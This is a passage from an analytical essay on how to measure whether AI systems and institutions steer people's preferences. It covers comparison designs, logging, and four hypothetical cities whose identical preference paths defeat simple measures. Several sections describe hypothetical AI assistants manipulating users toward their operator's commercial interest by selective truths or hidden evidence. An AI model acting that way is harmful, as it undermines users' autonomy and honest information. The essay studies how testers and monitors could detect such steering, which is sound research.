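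Even the "true" users in this study are simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check the estimates. They follow a formula, adapted from an economic theory, in which people drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also set up the circle so that users become more predictable in one region, which means a long-term recommender can perform better by moving them there. The study therefore shows that the method can detect a kind of manipulation the researchers built in, but it doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate anyone.

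The training data were also unusually helpful. In half of the histories, the recommender picked its slates at random from a fixed set. In the other half, it showed the random feed's own slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the slates matched the baseline exactly. Few real platforms would have data like this. The method still worked when its formula for users' choices was somewhat wrong, but larger errors made the results worse.

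*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes a further problem with real viewing records, which is that past choices may change later ones or people may simply differ from the start. Suppose 82% of those who watch a crime series on Monday watch one again on Tuesday. Perhaps everyone began with a 50% chance of watching, and Monday's episode raised it to 82% for those who saw it. Or perhaps half the audience always has a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and nobody's taste changed. Two evenings of data can't distinguish these explanations, and longer histories help only with further assumptions about how people differ. The way companies produce the records can also mislead analysts. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard practices, including the A/B tests in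 which companies compare versions of a product, can lead analysts to overlook something that affected both what users saw and how they responded.

A random feed isn't quite free of influence, either. It draws on existing videos, many of which people made because earlier recommenders promoted similar ones.

### Keeping someone to compare with

To avoid relying on a model of its citizens' minds, a society needs a comparison with real people. Four designs allow this comparison, and each measures something slightly different.

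| Design | Baseline it identifies | If exposed people influence the others | Once everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never exposed | What a user would want if they alone had abstained | The comparison group moves too, so steering looks too small | There is nobody left to compare with |
| Staggered introduction | What a town would want if the system had arrived later | Waiting towns move if influence crosses their borders | The comparison ends with the last town |
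| Surveys begun before exposure | What people wanted beforehand, plus a projection of where they were heading | No problem if the surveys start before anyone is exposed | Still possible, but depends entirely on the projection |
| Randomised removal | What a user would want if they stopped now | People who stop still hear from those who haven't | Still possible, but misses effects that outlast use |

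Comparing users of an AI assistant with non-users can understate its influence, because users also affect what other people want. Suppose using the assistant moves someone's wishes by 10 points, and other people's use moves them by up to 8 more, in proportion to the share who use it. When half the population uses it, users have moved 14 points and non-users 4. When nearly everybody does, users have moved 18 points and non-users 8. The difference between the groups is 10 points each time, so a comparison with the last few non-users misses almost half of the change in users' wishes. Non-users will usually also differ from users in other ways, because most of them chose not to use the assistant.

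Introducing the system town by town, in random order, removes much of the error that arises when people with the system influence people without it. If people influence only their neighbours, preferences move 18 points in a town with the system and don't move in a town still waiting for it, so the difference between the towns is the whole effect. If a quarter of the influence crosses town borders and almost every other town has the system, preferences in the waiting town move 2 points and the difference is only 16. But companies usually launch products where they expect customers, or everywhere at once, and few borders limit the influence of a national AI chatbot or feed.

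A staggered rollout also stops providing an uninfluenced comparison once the last town gets the system. Take the slow influence from the previous section, which each year closes 5% of what remains of a 50-point gap. If the last town gets the system three years after the first, comparing the two just before then would show about 7 points of steering. Thirty years after the first town started, it will have moved 39.3 points and the last town 37.5. Comparing them then would show less than 2 points, which is only the effect of starting three years earlier.

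Surveys that begin before anyone is exposed don't have this deadline, but they need a forecast of how opinion would have changed anyway. Suppose surveyors start work ten steps before a campaign, in the city where only the asthma study is changing minds. By the time the campaign starts, the share of street that residents want for cars has fallen from 70% to 58%. Ten steps later it would have been 50.8% without the campaign. Extending the earlier fall in a straight line gives 46%, which understates the campaign's effect by almost 5 points, while assuming that opinion would have stayed at 58% overstates it by about 7. Interviewing the same people each time shows who changed, but not always why. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* used such a panel to study how Americans responded to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found competing effects of the policy itself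 and of party politics.

Randomised removal is the only one of the four that researchers can start after everyone is exposed. It is also the most likely to give false reassurance, as the lack of any effect from switching off X's algorithm suggests. In the slow example, suppose people who stop using the system after thirty years drift back at 5% a year. After a year without it, they would differ by only 2.5 points from people who kept using it, although the system had moved both groups by almost 40 points.

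The best plan is probably to combine these designs. Surveys would start early, the system would reach towns in random order, and a few towns would wait much longer than the rest. Those towns would have to agree to wait, and they would miss out on the benefits if the system is useful. No such design can show how a whole society's preferences would develop over thirty years without AI, because the waiting towns would still buy, watch and vote on things that the rest of the country had shaped. Analysts would have to estimate shorter-term effects from the experiments and extend them with a model.

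### What to record now

Some of the records that such comparisons need are easy to keep but can't be recreated later. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) builds on the fact that chatbots and recommenders choose their outputs partly at random. The same question could have produced a different answer, so every exchange is a tiny experiment. To learn from these experiments, the company must record at least one output that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that output was relative to the one shown.

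Suppose residents ask a chatbot about a road closure, and it could give each of them either an emotional answer or a factual one. It may tailor both answers to the person, which would make a simple comparison of the two groups misleading. But chance decides which answer a resident sees. If the emotional answer was recorded as three times as likely as the factual one, it had a 75% chance within that pair, and the analyst can correct for this. The analyst could then survey residents a month later to test whether emotional answers influenced them more.

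The method estimates the effect of emotional answers as the chatbot writes them, so it does not separate the effect of the emotion from that of whatever else tends to come with it. It also compares the effects of one kind of answer with those of another, and does not estimate what a person would want after a year without the chatbot. To estimate that, the records would have to be part of one of the larger designs.

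If a company hasn't kept the alternatives, researchers can sometimes generate them later by putting the same question to the same model, but they need the saved conversation and the old version of the model. Athey and colleagues say that developers have kept many, but not all, of their old language models available for a time, while recommender companies have usually been worse at this. Keeping old versions would let later researchers check what a system would have told people in 2026. But saved conversations are very private, so someone would need to control who could use them and for what.

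Records of exposure matter as much as records of content. A later comparison needs to know when each town or group got access to the AI system, which version it got, how heavily people used it and why some got it before others. If chance partly determined the order, the company should record that too. It would also help to log when officials announced each political decision and when they carried it out, and to note which decisions a court or a budget crisis forced on them, since those forced decisions can serve as instruments.

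The surveys should ask whether people support current policies, but also what results they want, what they believe a policy would do and what their core beliefs are. The answers would help later analysts distinguish changes in preferences from changes in beliefs about facts. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute for asking them beforehand, as Stockholm's drivers showed. Many adults already use AI systems every day, so a survey now can't record what they wanted before they started. It can still do so for people who have barely started, including children, and it can record what people want before new systems are released.

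## Which changes of preference count as lost influence

In four hypothetical cities, residents all start out wanting 70% of the street space for cars. In each city, something pulls the share for cars towards 20%, and residents' preferences have only a weak effect (a = 0.2), so cars start with 30% of the space. Over the next twenty steps, residents of all four cities come to want much less space for cars, but for different reasons.

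In the learning city, newspapers report a sound study of traffic and asthma, and its findings lead residents towards 20%. In the persuaded city, most residents use an AI assistant run by a company that sells bus-lane cameras. The assistant talks them towards 20% because that figure suits the company. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objectives end up in its users' preferences after long interaction.

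The deprived city has narrow medieval streets, no buses and very little money. The council keeps a few extra lanes open for as long as residents press for them. People who can't drive to work or to the hospital eventually give up the job or the appointments and then stop pressing, though nobody planned this. The contented city has equally narrow streets but good trams, and its residents find they enjoy the quiet. The learning city and the persuaded city have trams too.

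### One equation for four cities

In the learning city and the persuaded city, residents don't adapt to their streets. The study or the assistant moves them 8% of the way towards 20 in each step:

p(t+1) = 0.92·p(t) + 0.08·20 = 0.92·p(t) + 1.6

In the deprived city and the contented city, nobody argues with residents, but in each step they move 10% of the way towards what they have. What they have is 0.2·p(t) + 16, so

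p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.1·(0.2·p(t) + 16) = 0.92·p(t) + 1.6

The two equations are the same. After twenty steps, residents of every city want 29.4% of the street for cars and have 21.9%, and the figures match across cities at every earlier step. The table shows the result of each measure.

| Measure | Learning city | Persuaded city | Deprived city | Contented city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence: gap between wishes and streets, start to step 20 | 40 to 7.5 | 40 to 7.5 | 40 to 7.5 | 40 to 7.5 |
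| Held-fixed test | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Feedback test at step 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Baseline without whatever changed their minds | 40.6 points | 40.6 points | 40.6 points | 40.6 points |
| Baseline without AI | 0 | 40.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Process test | Passes, since residents know about the study and stand by their view | Fails if they would drop the view on learning whose interest it served | Fails if they would want wide roads once someone offered them | Passes, since they would refuse wide roads |
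| Option measure: streets they could get by asking | 16% to 36% | 16% to 36% | 16% to 36% | 16% to 36% |
| Option measure: ways to reach work and hospital | Car or tram | Car or tram | Car, if the road allows | Car or tram |

The measures that use only wishes and streets can't distinguish between the four cities. All four show circular responsiveness, even the one where people simply read the newspaper.

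The baseline without AI does single out the persuaded city, but only because the analyst chose to remove AI. If people in the learning city had heard about the study from an accurate chatbot, they would also score 40.6 on that row.

The process test uses different evidence. When Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted values in Claude's conversations, their instructions were to count a change, whatever its size, as genuine moral learning if the user had reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the result represented her own values. The rule is sensible, but a resident completely won over by the company's assistant may also feel that her new view is her own.

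The process test is unreliable in the deprived city too. A woman there may understand exactly why she stopped asking for a wider road, and may stand by that decision given her chances of getting one. Elster's test, which reopens the closed option, would flag her preference, but Williams's test, in which she learns how the preference formed, might not. Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that treating such preferences as failures of autonomy also gives public institutions poor guidance on what to do about them.

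### Why the paths can't settle it

A measure that uses only the paths of preferences and outcomes must give the same result for all four cities, because those paths are identical. If the learning city's change was legitimate and the persuaded city's wasn't, that result is wrong for at least one of them. Using a more sophisticated formula or collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

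Experiments help a little, because they can separate adaptation from argument. Suppose the councils gave cars 70% of the street for twenty steps, starting at step 20. Residents of the deprived and contented cities would get used to the wide roads and come to want 65%. Residents of the learning and persuaded cities would still end up wanting about 22%, because the streets have no effect on their wishes. But the experiment can't separate good arguments from bad ones, or resignation from pleasure.

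Carroll and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that choose how to act. Suppose it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, though their cases are mathematically identical. Suppose also that a coin flip determines which of them an AI system meets, and that the system is given only a description of the states, actions and scores. Whatever rule the system follows, it will treat either Bob or Diana wrongly.

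One objection is that a model that leaves out the difference between Bob and Diana is just a bad model. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice, especially if people have to express it all as scores. A designer can write a special rule for Bob, but a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties all at once, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every case.

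The objection has more force for a measurement, since an analyst who studies one city can record more about it. She could add one variable for the figure that the evidence supports and another for the figure that suits the company. Preferences would then move towards the first figure in the learning city and towards the second in the persuaded city. But in the equation, both are still movement towards a number. The cities look different only because the analyst has labelled one number "evidence" and the other "interest", and she didn't get those labels from the equation, though they may well be correct.

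Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation have run into a similar problem. They often describe a situation with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others, but two situations can have equations of the same form even when people judge their causes differently. If two bolts of lightning strike a dry forest, and either would have started the fire, it seems reasonable to call each of them a cause. Now suppose an assassin changes his mind and doesn't poison his victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote. The victim survives, but hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved him. The equations have the same form because the forest burns if either bolt strikes, and the victim lives if the coffee has no poison or has the antidote.

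*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes from cases like these that a definition of causation "must involve more than just the structural equations". It suggests adding defaults, which describe what normally happens. Coffee normally contains no poison, so the antidote had nothing to counteract. The modeller then has to justify the defaults as well as the equations.

Kanwal and Tran add beliefs to their model, which gives it another way to distinguish the cities. Their constraint on what they call epistemic integrity applies to each factual belief b that affects a person's preferences:

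E[error(b(t+1))] ≤ error(b(t))

In words, the system must not be expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate. An assistant that invented asthma statistics would break this rule, but newspapers that reported the study correctly wouldn't. The company's assistant could also follow the rule by telling residents only true things about asthma and never mentioning what bus lanes do to deliveries. Their beliefs about asthma would become more accurate, their beliefs about deliveries wouldn't change, and the company would still get its 20%. The rule also hardly applies to the deprived city, where people may be right that nobody will widen the road.

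Most people would separate the learning city from the persuaded one by asking about honesty and awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. Manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal, without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion means using honest, rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. For example, it is hard to classify an assistant that tells the truth but leaves out the inconvenient parts.

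### Could a measure just name the source?

Supporters of a plain measure can argue that it should show only who or what changed people's preferences, and by how much, leaving the public to judge whether the changes were legitimate. Police accident records are somewhat similar, since an officer can record that a lorry hit a cyclist without deciding who was at fault.

Naming the source beside each number works well for two of the cities. The report would list "asthma study, 40.6 points" for the city that learned something and "camera company's assistant, 40.6 points" for the city that was persuaded. People could then argue about whether the assistant had behaved badly, which is the right question.

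But the report would read "the streets, 40.6 points" for both the deprived city and the contented city, so a reader could not tell that residents of one of them had stopped going to hospital.

It is also unclear who had power over the residents of the deprived city, where no one meant to change anybody's wishes. Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes (2012) argue about cases like this in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue about American housing. Lukes says that power belongs to people or groups who could have acted otherwise, even if they didn't intend the effect or only failed to act. If an official could have found the money for a bus but never thought of it, Lukes would say that she had power over the residents. If nobody could have done anything, he would call their situation structural and say that no one had power over them.

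Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. She would count any serious and unequal limit on people's freedom that society created and could remove, even if no single person is to blame. One of her examples is the US Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes between the start of its programme and the early 1960s. Less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency backed white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive areas. Hayward argues that this policy also gave white homeowners new interests, centred on property values and the neighbourhoods that supported them.

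The agency no longer discriminates, but she argues that homeowners who pursue such interests still help keep housing unequal. A report on who shaped their preferences would accurately name officials who left office long ago, but it wouldn't help much with deciding what to change now.

Even Lukes's narrower approach requires judgement, because someone has to decide who could have acted otherwise. He describes the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the US defence secretary said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond. Meanwhile, a Michigan sheriff ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. Whether the law prevented federal officials from acting sooner depends partly on what they should have been willing to do. *Re-structuring Power* (Bates, 2010) argues that some real cases fit neither Hayward's account nor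 Lukes's.

The amount of steering is also open to dispute, because it depends on the comparison. If the deprived city had had wide roads, its residents would have gone on wanting 70%, which gives the 40.6 points in the table. If it had instead had a good bus service, people who could reach the hospital by bus might also have wanted fewer lanes for cars and ended up near 29%. Measured steering would then be about zero, even though the lack of a bus service is what harmed the residents.

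*Power and luck* argues that every conception of power carries moral and political assumptions, including those that social scientists present as purely analytic. This seems too strong for the simplest numbers. The council in the deprived city passes on 2 of every 10 points that residents want, regardless of anyone's politics. The assumptions enter when someone chooses this number to publish, or chooses the city with wide roads rather than the city with buses as the comparison.

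The causation literature suggests a reasonable way to handle this. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds normality to structural equations, and *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) argues for keeping the two separate. On that view, the equations describe an objective feature of the system, while judgements about what caused what are "partly objective and partly value-laden". A measure of influence could keep a similar separation by stating the comparison next to the result, as in "40.6 points, compared with a city that has wide roads" and "about zero, compared with a city that has buses". The defence of a plain measure then holds in a weaker form, because analysts can report how far preferences moved relative to a stated alternative without judging the change, but they can't choose the alternative without deciding what residents could reasonably have expected.

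### Which measure for which question

Lukes borrows from the philosopher Peter Morriss the question of why we need a concept of power at all. Morriss gives a practical purpose (finding out who can get things done), a moral one (deciding whom to hold responsible) and an evaluative one (judging how much freedom and power a society gives its citizens). These purposes are different enough that one number can't serve all three.

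Many of the disputes about influence also mix up separate questions, each of which calls for a different experiment.

| Question | What the tester changes | Result at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Do institutions still respond? | What residents want, throughout | The streets move 2 points for every 10, in all four cities |
| Do people's earlier wishes still matter? | What residents wanted at the start | The streets move 0.4 points for every 10, in all four cities |
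| Is a system choosing people's wishes? | The figure that suits whoever runs the system | Wishes move 8.1 points for every 10 in the persuaded city, and not at all in the learning city |

A residents' group deciding whether to lobby the council needs the answer to the first question, the held-fixed test. The answer is discouraging in all four cities, because changing people's views will barely change the streets, regardless of how people formed those views.

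The feedback test suits people who want to know whether a past decision is still binding. Someone who worries about gradual disempowerment might ask whether people's preferences from before AI spread through the economy affected later outcomes. A score of 0.04 means they had very little effect. That would be alarming if the preferences were about keeping elections, but much less so if they were about parking.

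The third question calls for the earlier experiment of changing the figure that a campaign favours. This is quite practical with software, because the tester can run copies of the assistant with different instructions about what the company sells and compare what they tell residents. For example, the tester could tell one copy that the company sells car parks instead of cameras. If that copy praises wide roads, the company was choosing residents' wishes. If it explains the same asthma study in the same way, residents' wishes only happened to suit the company.

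The test also works when residents' wishes stay the same. An assistant that hid the asthma study would keep residents at 70%, and a monitor who looked only for changes would miss it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To catch an assistant that hides the evidence, the tester has to ask what residents would want if the company's interest had been different or the study had come out the other way.

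In the contented city, the tester would change the council's plan. As written, the equation implies that residents would get used to any plan, so moving the plan's target by 10 points would move their wishes by 8.1, as in the persuaded city. But people who really have discovered that they like quiet wouldn't come to like a motorway. The equation fits their response to the one plan they have lived with, but only a different plan could show whether they would adapt to any plan. In the deprived city, nobody chose the medieval streets, so there is no operator whose interest the tester could change. The option measure is more useful there because it shows directly that people without a usable road can't get to hospital.

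### What people would still disagree about

Separating the questions lets supporters of the held-fixed test and the feedback test accept each other's numbers instead of arguing over which gives the true amount of influence. They can still disagree about how long an earlier wish should count, and the answer probably varies from case to case. A patient may want her written instructions to bind her doctors after she becomes confused, but few people would want a city to follow traffic opinions from thirty years ago.

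Supporters of a baseline would still have to agree on what conditions to compare against. In the example of the deprived city with no bus, more measurement can help researchers learn what residents would want if they had one, but not whether residents were owed at least a bus.

There is also no agreement on whether to judge a change by the preferences people had before it or after it. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on reflective endorsement uses the preferences people finally hold. A system passes if people's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by those preferences, stays below some limit. Thoroughly persuaded residents would be satisfied, so the company's assistant would pass. Kanwal and Tran would rely on their other constraints to stop it, mainly the budget for influence. Someone judging by residents' initial preferences would object to the assistant, but might also object to the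 asthma study if residents began by disliking cyclists. A neutral judge could decide instead, but people would then disagree about who that should be.

The remaining dispute is about whether influence can be lost when nobody gains it. The company gained the control over residents' wishes that residents lost in the persuaded city, but no one gained anything in the deprived city. Lukes would look for an official who could have helped, while Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, offers a standard that doesn't need one. She holds that power relations are more legitimate the more they let the people they affect help to reshape them. By that standard, the deprived city was doing badly from the start, when residents wanted 70% and could get 30%. They had little influence to lose, and lowering their demands mostly made this harder to see.
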